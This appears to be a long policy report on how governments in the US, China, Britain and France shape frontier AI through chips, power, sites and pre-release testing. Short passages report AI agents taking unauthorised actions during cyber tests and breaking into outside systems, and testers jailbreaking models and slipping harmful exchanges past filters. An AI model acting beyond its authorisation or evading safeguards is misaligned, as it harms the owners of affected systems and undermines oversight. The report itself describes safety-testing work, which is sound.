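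The accord was faster than legislation. Six companies accepted outside auditors on one day in September, while Congress had spent months on bills without passing one. The accord also goes further than the voluntary commitments of 2023, which promised that independent experts would do some of the security testing of models before release, but did not promise outside audits of a company's controls or oversight of those controls by a board committee. Executive pressure can also change what a developer does. In June, Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5 to get the government's restrictions lifted.

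That episode also shows the drawback, which is that a company that disagreed had little time to object. Pressure works best on companies that need something from the president, and it can weaken when he loses interest or wants something from them. A later president could drop the accord without revoking anything.

Democrats in Congress made a similar complaint about the task force. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. In *The Myth of Inevitability*, Rubenstein (2026) argues that if Congress doesn't act, the states have an opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens.

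A draft bill from Anthropic shows how a statute could strengthen the same system. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and review each large developer regularly. If they found an imminent danger of a kind the bill lists, they would have to report it to the department within 72 hours. Under the accord, by contrast, the auditor's findings go to the company's board.

The bill would also limit the executive. Only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of catastrophe from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A company that has been through both the Fable 5 order and the Pentagon's boycott has an obvious interest in having a court make such decisions, but its competitors would get the same protection. Baker Botts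 notes that the bill would also override some state laws.

The accord's signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Michael is less enthusiastic about legislation. On 4 November, the day after the midterm elections, he warned that without a framework people trusted, "535 legislators" might write a law that could "kill the industry".

The elections made that somewhat more likely, but Democrats still can't pass a law alone. They would need as many as four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and many more Republicans in both chambers to override a veto.

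The more immediate change is that Democrats will run the committees from January, so they will choose which bills get hearings and can issue subpoenas without Republican votes. A committee could demand the first audit reports, or ask a company under oath when it discovered an incident and whom it told. Administration officials might resist by claiming executive privilege, a president's right to keep some internal advice confidential, but the companies have no such privilege. The companies will be hiring auditors and writing their minimum standards just as the new committees start work.

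## China, Britain and France: other executives' choices

The Trump administration bargains with developers partly because no statute gives it a general power to test or license their models. Executives in China, Britain and France face different limits. The Chinese government requires tests before a public AI service launches, but the country's developers are short of chips. The British prime minister has the parliamentary majority to pass a testing law, but American companies own most of the models that worry him. The French president can offer developers nuclear electricity, but the European Union sets the main rules on frontier models.

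### China: planned sites and cheap power

Chinese planners have much more say over where data centres go than an American president does. The National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning ministry, writes national plans for data centres and power lines. Officials, usually provincial ones, must review the energy use of large projects before construction. The state owns the two main grid companies.

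In February 2022 the commission and three other agencies completed a scheme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". Most Chinese internet users and technology companies are in the east, but land and electricity are cheaper in the north and west. The scheme steers data centres towards ten clusters in eight regions, including Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou. Planners want these more remote regions to take work where a short delay is acceptable, such as training models.

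The delay from using a distant data centre hardly matters for AI. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, so a round trip to a data centre 2,000 kilometres away takes at least 20 milliseconds. A stock trader would care about that delay, but someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer would not notice it.

The state grid companies also carry western electricity to eastern cities over ultra-high-voltage lines, which lose less power over long distances than ordinary ones. China added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, roughly nine times as much as the United States. Much of the new capacity in both countries was solar and wind, which rarely run at full output.

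In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Data centres with foreign chips did not qualify. Chinese chips reportedly used 30 to 50 per cent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same output, so with the full discount a developer's electricity cost per answer would be:

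1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

That is 65 to 75 per cent of what an H20 user would pay without the discount. The discount therefore more than covers the extra electricity, but it does not make up for slower chips or for rewriting software to run on them.

Provinces have sometimes built more computing capacity than customers wanted. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many data centres in western China were using only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity. Local officials get credit for investment, so they have a reason to announce a data centre before it has customers. Xi Jinping asked publicly that July whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The central government planned a network to sell the idle computing power, but combining capacity from different data centres is difficult because they use many different chips.

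Companies have also departed from the plan. While Beijing was limiting imports of American chips, several developers rented Nvidia's newest ones in South-East Asia instead of moving to a subsidised site in Gansu.

Even so, China has built a lot of AI computing power. Its industry ministry counted 788 exaflops (788 billion billion operations per second) in June 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 16-bit precision. The total includes older chips and idle data centres, so it is a poor measure of how much computing power a frontier developer can get in one place.

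### China: tests before a public launch

Since 15 August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and a filing before offering people in China generative AI that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system.

Suppose the company with the one-gigawatt data centre were Chinese and wanted to launch a chatbot. Under the national standard, its staff would write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks and try at least 1,000 of them on the model. 90 per cent of the answers would have to be acceptable. The model would also have to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, and could refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set of legitimate ones. The last requirement stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse every political question.

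The company would send its results to the regulator's provincial office, which can test the model itself before passing the case to Beijing. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. Baidu unveiled its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until the end of August, although officials were still writing the rules for much of that time.

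This is a stronger power over release than the American executive has, but officials mostly use it against dangers such as political content, discrimination, breaches of privacy and inaccurate answers, which are among the standard's 31 risks. The standard sets no comparable pass mark for a model's ability to hack software or escape its developer's control. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024 and revised in 2025, discusses loss of control and biological weapons, but it is voluntary.

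The filing rules also exempt research and internal use, so a Chinese company can train a frontier model and let its own staff use it for months without filing, much as an American company can.

Separate rules on human-like services, such as AI companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. Under the regulator's draft of December 2025, providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a person would have to take over if a user threatened suicide. Children would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. A service with a million registered users, or 100,000 active each month, would need a security assessment. These measures protect individual users and could affect a popular companion app more than a frontier model for programmers.

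### Britain: AI Growth Zones

British ministers have less direct control over electricity than Chinese planners, but more control over planning decisions than an American president. Local councils decide most applications for data centres, though in England ministers can "call in" an application and decide it themselves. Developers of very large projects can also seek a direction that moves them into the national infrastructure process. Ministers began opening this route to data centres with a published statement (UK Parliament, *National Infrastructure Planning*, 2025). The law firm CMS complained that nobody knew which data centres would count as nationally significant. In October 2026, eight months later than promised, the government published a draft policy to settle this.

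An AI Growth Zone is a place where the government concentrates these powers. Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) describes help with planning, priority for grid connections and, from April 2027, cheaper electricity where a data centre would relieve the grid. Scotland often has more wind power than its lines can carry south, so a data centre there could use electricity that would otherwise go to waste. The discount is up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. For a 500-megawatt data centre in Scotland running constantly at full load, the discount would come to:

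500 × 8,760 hours × £24 = £105 million a year

The department's own figure is up to £80 million, which would fit a data centre running at about three-quarters of full load.

By May 2026 Britain had five AI Growth Zones: Culham in Oxfordshire, the North East of England, Anglesey, South Wales and Lanarkshire. Lloyd (2026), in *AI Growth Zones*, told Parliament that companies had committed over £28 billion to them. The government wanted each zone to be able to supply at least 500 megawatts by 2030, or 2.5 gigawatts in all.

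| Zone | What the plans promised | What independent checks found |
|---|---|---|
| North East | Up to £20 billion of investment; OpenAI's Stargate UK | OpenAI paused Stargate UK in 2026; Cobalt Park, the only site named for it, has about 35 MW |
| Lanarkshire | An £8.2 billion development | The Guardian found that the project had misrepresented its power plans |
| South Wales | A cluster from Newport to Bridgend | Nebius agreed to install AI equipment at Newport, the zone's first announced commercial commitment |

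Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* found no planning applications for more capacity at Cobalt Park. OpenAI blamed the pause on energy costs and uncertainty over copyright, but a former government technology official suspected that it was also reducing risk before selling shares to the public. Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026) reports on the dispute in Lanarkshire, where the datacentre's developers had described a power supply as large as a nuclear reactor's output.

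Some of the promised investment was never a commitment. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that the government later described the North East zone's £20 billion as an estimate of what it would take to use the site's electricity. Ten large data centres there had received planning permission six months before the zone existed. EuropeanPowell, a blogger critical of the zones, advised on the Spotlight on Corruption report that obtained this information, but the dates are hard to dismiss. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* similarly found little evidence of faster planning, though the zones are young and the electricity discounts have not started.

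### Britain: the queue for electricity

The government thinks Britain needs 6 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity by 2030. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* counted about 1.6 gigawatts of data centres of every kind, or 4.9 gigawatts including those due by 2030 that already had planning permission. Many of the older buildings cannot cool modern AI chips.

Planning permission is of little use to a data centre without electricity. Requests to connect to the British transmission grid grew from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government reforms could see datacentres jump grid connection queue*. Data centres alone later accounted for about 73 gigawatts of requests, many of them for speculative projects, while peak demand for the whole of Great Britain is about 45 gigawatts.

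The company Nscale chose a site outside the zones, at Loughton in Essex, for what it called Britain's largest AI supercomputer. TechRadar's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* reports that the project needed 90 megawatts, which the local network operator said would not be available until the early 2030s. In March 2026 the site was still a scaffolding yard. Microsoft withdrew from the project in October.

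On 28 October the government of Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, offered developers the Data Centre Covenant. The Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) lists the Covenant's five tests. A data centre should pay its share of energy costs, invest in its local community, meet environmental standards, support British jobs and suppliers, and strengthen national security. In return, ministers can help projects they judge "strategic" get grid connections sooner. Like Biden's order on federal land, the Covenant sets conditions in exchange for a site's power, but none of the five tests requires a developer to let the government test its models.

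The most disputed part would let ministers help transfer another data centre's connection contract to a strategic project. Companies have paid for these contracts, and banks have lent against them. The government has not explained whether a transfer would need the owner's consent or whether the owner would receive compensation. BCLP's *The UK Government’s Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026) points out that most of the other measures were already government policy.

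Ministers cannot reorder the grid connection queue on their own, because the energy regulator, Ofgem, sets many of the rules. In July 2026 Ofgem proposed that data centres of 40 megawatts or more put up a refundable security of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt, according to Mondaq's *Connecting New GB Data Centres*. The developer of a one-gigawatt data centre would have to put up £237.5 million to £712.5 million, and would lose it if it dropped out. The requirement should discourage speculation, though Microsoft will find the money more easily than a new company.

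Sites that already have a grid connection have become more valuable. Brookfield and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund plan to use an existing connection at the Drax power station in northern England for a data center. The first phase, of up to 100 megawatts, could open in early 2028, according to EnterpriseAM's *QIA and Brookfield back a GBP 2.5 bn data center* (2026).

### Britain: the AI Security Institute

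Britain has had more success testing models than building places to train them. The government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes AISI as the largest government team working on AI safety and security. AISI's budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of its American counterpart. The October 2026 Budget added £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence, but that money also covers schools, hospitals and councils, so only part of it can go to AISI.

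No statute gives AISI access to models. Developers provide it voluntarily, partly because AISI's staff find problems that the companies have missed. In September 2025 OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded by changing its software, its enforcement or the classifiers that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic said that month that AISI had found a way to disguise harmful exchanges so that its filters missed them, and that it had redesigned the safeguard instead of blocking only that method.

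These are the developers' own accounts, but they describe specific changes. AISI also measured how long its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works on many subjects. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still broke every system they tried, and AISI cannot take credit for the whole increase because developers were also doing their own work.

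AISI's findings do not oblige a developer to delay a release. In a debate reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026, and that Anthropic released it anyway. The US government then used export controls to interrupt the release. It is unclear whether the two governments were worried about the same flaw.

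Testing dangerous models can itself be risky. AISI ran 122 cyber tests between 25 and 28 July 2026 and recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Some of these actions reached real systems, although AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI's access to new models proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold newer models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that, before the request, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release, but Anthropic had not provided Mythos 5.1.

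The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that Britain had regained access. AISI was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

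### Why Britain still has no frontier AI law

The Labour party promised binding rules for frontier developers before it won the 2024 election. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would make the voluntary testing agreements compulsory, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. He expected no objection from Trump. The government did not publish a bill.

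The Guardian reported in 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay close to the Trump administration. They were also in a long fight with musicians and writers over copyright, an issue that any AI bill would have reopened. Public opinion was not an obstacle. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* cites a YouGov poll in which 90 per cent supported requiring companies to get approval before training frontier models. Ministers argued publicly that existing regulators could control AI where people use it, such as in hospitals or banks, but that approach does little about a model that causes harm during training.

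The British government faced pressure to change course in 2026. In September, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, which the bill defines partly by an ability to make the British authorities ineffective (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*). The bill had no government support, and bills from individual members rarely become law. The government rejected a proposal for a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

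Narayan, the UK's AI minister, promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". In response, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, said his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

On 30 November Burnham warned MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He cited a letter from AISI, which found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists his response, including a cabinet committee he will chair and a campaign for an international agreement while Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The government will also pass the Cyber Security and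 Resilience Bill, which makes essential services and data centres report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government did not announce a law requiring developers to submit their models for testing.

Burnham could probably pass a statute making AISI's access to models a condition of doing business in Britain, because his party has a large majority. But an American developer might respond by launching later in Britain, and the White House could again order it not to share models with AISI, which a British statute could not overrule.

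### France: nuclear power and ready sites

The French executive has an unusual asset for attracting data centres. The state has owned all of the electricity company EDF since 2023, and EDF runs the country's 57 nuclear reactors. They produce about two-thirds of its electricity. In 2024 France exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported, so its average surplus was:

89,000 gigawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 10.2 gigawatts

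On average, France could therefore have run ten one-gigawatt data centres on the electricity it sold abroad. It has much less to spare on cold winter evenings, because many French homes use electric heating. In 2022, when EDF had to shut many reactors for inspections and repairs, France imported more electricity than it exported.

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the French government offered investors 35 sites already checked for land and grid access. The publicly owned power company EDF offered four more on its own land, with 2 gigawatts of grid connections between them. Some of EDF's sites are former power stations, which still have strong grid lines nearby. RTE, the publicly owned transmission company, set up a faster connection procedure for very large customers near its main lines. Developers can therefore skip much of the search that American companies do by sending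 requests to several utilities.

The French government controls permits more directly than Washington does. Prefects, who represent the central state in each department, decide on environmental authorisations. Mayors normally grant building permits, but a bill that the National Assembly first passed in June 2025 would let ministers transfer this decision to the state for major data centres by giving them a national status. Governments have lacked an absolute majority in the National Assembly since 2022, which makes such laws slower to pass.

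At the summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment (about $112 billion at the time). At Jensen Huang's estimate of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about two gigawatts of fully equipped data centres.

| Project | Announced plan | Progress and schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Campus at Fouju, near Paris, backed by the Emirati fund MGX | €30 billion to €50 billion for up to 1 GW, later 1.4 GW | Construction planned from 2026, first operation in 2028 |
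| Brookfield | €20 billion, including a site at Cambrai of up to 1 GW | Building in stages until 2030 |
| Fluidstack supercomputer | €10 billion for 1 GW, with a first phase in 2026 | No start of operations is known |
| Mistral, at Bruyères-le-Châtel | Several billion euros | About 44 MW, due to open in mid-2026 |

Mistral, France's leading AI developer, borrowed $830 million for its 44-megawatt data centre, which is less than a twentieth of the size first announced for the Fouju campus. The €109 billion was mostly intentions that would take years to carry out, so the small amount built so far does not mean that investors have broken their promises. But it was misleading to present the total as money ready to spend. A site with a power connection shortens a company's wait for electricity, but the company still needs chips, construction workers and customers.

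### What France decides and what Brussels decides

The French government has much less power of its own over safety. In January 2025 it created a national institute for evaluating AI, INESIA, by bringing together existing public bodies. INESIA does research and tests, but it cannot demand access to a model or block a release.

The AI Act, an EU regulation in force since August 2024, covers developers that offer general-purpose models anywhere in the Union. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Meta's Llama 3.1, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, would exceed the EU threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

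| Decision | European Union | French government |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for frontier developers | The AI Act sets them and the European Commission enforces them | No power to add a separate system |
| Access to a model for testing | The Commission can demand it | INESIA can ask |
| Withdrawing a dangerous model | The Commission can order it | Can use other laws, such as criminal law |
| AI in hiring, schools and similar uses | The AI Act sets the rules | National authorities do most of the enforcement |
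| Military and national-security AI | Outside the AI Act | Decides for itself |
| Power plants and building permits | Sets environmental standards | Decides |
| Cheap electricity for chosen companies | The Commission can block unlawful subsidies | Can propose it |

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the strongest legal power over frontier models among the jurisdictions compared here, although the Act largely exempts research before a model reaches the market.

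France still influences the rules, because national governments negotiate EU laws. In November 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in arguing that codes of conduct would be enough for general-purpose models. Macron worried that binding rules would hold back European developers such as Mistral. The final AI Act kept binding duties but put the heaviest ones only on the most powerful models. The Commission's planned Cloud and AI Development Act would expand the EU's role in infrastructure, with the aim of tripling data-centre capacity within five to seven years (BCLP's *If you build it will they come*).

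### The four executives compared

| Channel | United States | China | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Licenses exports | Limits imports; provinces reward users of Chinese chips | Depends on foreign suppliers | Depends on foreign suppliers |
| Sites and permits | Offers federal land; local governments decide on most private sites | Plans regions centrally; provinces sometimes overbuild | Can take over planning decisions in England | Offers checked sites; prefects decide on environmental permits |
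| Electricity | Emergency orders and pressure on regulators | State grid companies and provincial discounts | Grid priority; discounts from 2027 | State-owned nuclear plants and faster connections |
| Safety before release | Voluntary cyber review | Compulsory tests, mostly of content | Voluntary tests by AISI | EU duties; a national institute without legal powers |
| Results by late 2026 | No finished private data centre on the Energy Department's sites; several models changed after official pressure | Large capacity, some of it idle; hundreds of services filed | Few new data centres in the zones; AISI findings led to changed safeguards | Large pledges, with most of the capacity still to come |

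Four countries are too few to estimate the effect of any one policy, because they differ in several ways. China has compulsory tests before launch and fewer advanced chips, so it is unclear how much the tests contribute to its developers' lag behind American ones. France could offer power quickly because it had spent decades building reactors, and Britain could not copy that by changing its planning rules.

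The idle data centres in western China suggest that a government cannot get useful computing power simply by ordering construction. AISI's reports to OpenAI and Anthropic show that a government tester can improve safeguards without a statute, at least while the companies and the US government are willing to allow the testing.

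## How much leaders' choices change outcomes

The effect of a decision is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe the latter. For example, OpenAI changed its safeguards after AISI reported weaknesses in them, but it might have found some of the same weaknesses itself a few months later.

The effect of a leader's choice can be measured against what would have happened if the same leader had chosen differently, or if someone else had held the office. The two comparisons can give different answers. If almost any president would have restricted chip sales to China in 2022, the restriction may have mattered a great deal while the choice of president hardly mattered. Trump kept the core of Biden's chip controls, which fits that view. But he repealed Biden's 2023 AI order, which Kamala Harris would presumably have kept if she had won in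 2024, so the repeal depended much more on who was president.

Outcomes affect who leads, so comparing outcomes under successive leaders isn't enough to show how much the leaders' choices mattered. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* points out that coups are less likely when growth is good, and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession. A leader who takes over in a slump may therefore get credit for a recovery that was coming anyway.

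### Deaths in office as a natural experiment

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) got around this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy. Jones and Olken left out assassinations, which political or economic trouble might provoke. Their data covered 130 countries from 1945 to 2000 and included 57 deaths they could use.

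For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth varies between five-year periods even when the leader stays the same, so they tested whether it changed more than usual. They squared each change and divided it by the squared change expected from that country's ordinary fluctuations. The average of these ratios, which they call J, should be about 1 if leaders make no difference.

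J came to 1.312. If successive leaders are no more alike than any other two, the size of the effect is:

**Effect = √((J − 1) × σ² ÷ T)**

Here σ is the normal year-to-year variation in growth, about 6 percentage points, and T is the five years in each period:

√(0.312 × 6² ÷ 5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points of growth a year

That is the effect of one standard deviation in leader quality, roughly the gap between an average leader and one who is better than 84 per cent of the others. After five years, it would make an economy almost 8 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been. As a check, Jones and Olken repeated the test as if each leader had died five or six years earlier, and found nothing unusual.

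The effect came from autocracies, where it was 2.1 percentage points, and was strongest under autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. In democracies, the deaths had no detectable effect on growth in the main tests.

This doesn't prove that democratic leaders have no influence. When a president dies, the vice president usually comes from the same party, and the method can't detect a leader's influence if the successor would do much the same thing. Economic growth is also a demanding test, because a leader can change a policy without visibly changing the whole economy. Jones and Olken did find changes in inflation after autocrats died, but the evidence on taxes, spending and trade was ambiguous.

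For AI, the finding about constraints is more useful than the 1.5 points. A president needs Congress to override state AI laws, but his officials can approve chip exports under a power Congress has already delegated, and they usually do so confidentially. The choice of president therefore probably matters more for chip exports than for state AI laws. This is an extrapolation, because the study did not compare different policies within one democracy.

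### Why individual leaders are hard to judge

Jones and Olken showed that leaders matter on average, but not which ones were good. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9 per cent afterwards. That fits what historians know about his policies, but a single comparison could also reflect luck.

In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate each leader's contribution to economic growth. They adapted a method that economists use to judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. A class can do well by luck or because the school is good, so the method moves each teacher's result towards the average. For national leaders, this adjustment reduces the result to about a sixth of its original size, so a leader whose country grew 3 percentage points faster than normal would get credit for only about half a point.

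Of 650 leaders who served for at least three years, Easterly and Pennings found only about 45 whose effect on economic growth could be distinguished from zero. Seretse Khama, Botswana's first president, had the largest positive effect. Raoul Cédras, whose coup in Haiti led to crippling foreign sanctions, had the clearest negative one. Autocrats were not over-represented in this group, because growth in autocracies is also more erratic, which makes a leader's effect harder to detect.

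In simulations by Easterly and Pennings, average economic growth during a leader's time in office was such a poor guide to the leader's effect that it was more accurate to assume every leader had none. The version they published in 2025 measures uncertainty differently but reaches a similar conclusion. Their estimates for individual leaders are weaker evidence of cause than the study of deaths because they don't have a random event for each leader. Failing to detect a leader's effect also doesn't show that the leader had none.

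AI progress during a president's term is a poor basis for crediting or blaming him, because models improved quickly under both Biden and Trump. Judging single decisions is more promising, because one can check whether officials carried them out and whether anyone then behaved differently.

### Whether agencies carry out orders

Officials often don't finish what a president tells them to do, or finish it late. *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), from Stanford University's HAI research institute, examined two AI orders from Trump's first term and a 2020 statute. The researchers could publicly verify implementation of less than 40 per cent of the requirements. Of the agencies examined, 88 per cent had not provided a plan identifying their powers to regulate AI.

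The institute then tracked Biden's 2023 order, which it divided into 150 requirements. It counted a requirement as implemented only if it found public evidence, such as an agency document or a news report, apart from the White House's own fact sheets. After 90 days the White House claimed to have completed all 21 requirements then due. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) confirmed 11, rated eight as "in progress" (unfinished or continuing) and found no conclusive evidence for the other two.

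The table also includes the institute's count at 180 days, from Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order*, and a count for the July 2025 AI Action Plan, from the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

| Policy | Items | Verified as complete | Partial or in progress | Not verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order, items due within 180 days | 69 | 49 (71%) | 11 | 9 |
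| 2023 order, all items at 180 days | 150 | 54 (36%) | 25 | 71, many not yet due |
| AI Action Plan, 27 August 2026 | 103 | 7 (7%) | 63 | 33 |

The plan consists of recommendations, many of them open-ended, and the two groups of researchers used different categories, so the percentages do not show that Biden's officials were ten times as diligent as Trump's. All the counts may also be too low, because agencies do some of this work in secret.

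A count also gives every item the same weight, so setting up a task force counts as much as making developers report on their models. The White House listed the reporting duty as done in January 2024, but Stanford HAI still rated it "in progress" that June, partly because the Commerce Department had not said which companies had to report. The institute did not update its ratings again, so there is no final score for the order, which Trump revoked seven months later.

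Nobody appears to have published a line-by-line count of how much of the 2025 and 2026 orders has been completed. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists who is responsible for each part of the Action Plan but not how much they have completed. There is evidence on some deadlines, however. The December 2025 order on state AI laws required three steps by 11 March 2026: a policy statement from the FTC, a list of "onerous" state laws, and conditions on broadband money. Six weeks after the deadline, agencies had not completed or announced any of them, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The FTC put out its statement for comment on 1 July, 16 weeks late.

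Agencies also had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards on their high-impact uses of AI or end those uses. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that some had complied, some had reclassified their systems and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the paperwork for 90 systems in use. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that an independent review was unfinished.

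The Wilson Center found that agencies had made the most progress on recommendations they could satisfy by publishing something, and much less on those that depended on construction, money from Congress or agreements with companies. For example, two data-centre projects had entered the federal fast-track permitting process, but the public record did not show that their permits were coming any sooner. The AI export programme had received 78 applications but had not named any priority packages.

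Pressure seems to make agencies more likely to carry out orders. After Stanford's 2022 study, Congress held hearings and asked agencies for regular updates, and Biden's 2023 order set clearer tasks and deadlines. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* reports that compliance improved over time. A president who keeps asking about an order after signing it will probably get more of it done.

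### What a delay costs

Suppose an order is fully carried out, and it delays a developer's next computing cluster. If the compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, the share of it left on a given date, after a delay of *d* years, is:

**Share left = 5⁻ᵈ**

| Delay | Compute available on a given date, compared with no delay |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 87% |
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 45% |
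| 12 months | 20% |

A six-month delay therefore leaves the developer with less than half the compute it would otherwise have on any given date, though it gets the missing compute six months later. Whether this matters depends on what else happens in those six months, such as a competitor's release or the discovery of a better safeguard.

The model applies only if the official delay holds up everything else. If a permit comes six months late but the transformers would have arrived five months late anyway, the permit delays the project by only one month. The model also doesn't fit a 30-day review of a finished AI model, because the developer can use its chips for other work during the review.

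Most developers have other sites. If the delayed site was due to supply 30 per cent of a company's compute, the company still has the other 70 per cent. On the fivefold trend, losing that 30 per cent sets the company back about 2.7 months, even if the site itself opens much later.

Better algorithms shorten the delay further. Suppose researchers cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Useful compute then grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year, and a developer that loses six months of hardware growth reaches any given level only about 3.6 months late. This assumes that researchers can keep working at full speed, but they need chips for their experiments, so the delay is probably between 3.6 and six months.

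A company can also take compute away from its customers. Say it planned to use 40 units for training and 60 for serving users, and the delayed site leaves it 30 units short. It could keep all 40 units for training and cut service to 30, half the planned amount. Training would not slow, but the company would lose revenue, and a company that depends on that revenue might cut training instead.

A policy that reduces growth every year causes a loss that compounds. If compute grew fourfold a year instead of fivefold, then after one year the developer would have 80 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have had, and after three years 51 per cent. The three-year loss is close to that from a one-off six-month delay, but it would keep growing. A lasting shortage of electricity could therefore matter more than a dramatic order that officials withdraw within weeks.

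### Spending, chips and the developers' own pauses

Most of the money driving AI progress is private. Tom's Hardware reported that, after their first-quarter results in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion in capital spending for the year, up 77 per cent from $410 billion in 2025. At Jensen Huang's estimate of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 12 to 14.5 gigawatts of fully equipped data centres, although the companies also spend on other things. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic, at its $200 million maximum, is less than 0.03 per cent of the four companies' planned spending.

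A president could more easily slow this spending than add to it. Trump's 25 per cent duty on advanced chips largely exempts those for American data centres. Without the exemption, the duty on a one-gigawatt data centre's roughly $35 billion of Nvidia products could reach $8.75 billion.

Physical supply limits the pace too. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory those chips use. New factories take years to build, so nothing a president signed in 2026 could have added much to that year's supply. While chips are scarce, export controls affect who gets them more than how many are made. Nvidia expected to lose no revenue from the November 2026 chip rule because other customers were waiting.

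In the summer and autumn of 2026, developers also paused some of their own work after their AI agents broke into outside systems. The table compares these pauses with the government's two best-known interventions that year.

| When in 2026 | Who decided | What stopped or waited | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Commerce Department | Anthropic's Fable 5 | 19 days |
| June to July | OpenAI, after a White House request | Full release of GPT-5.6 | 13 days |
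| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and getting rewards | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and outside cyber tests | Several weeks for the training |
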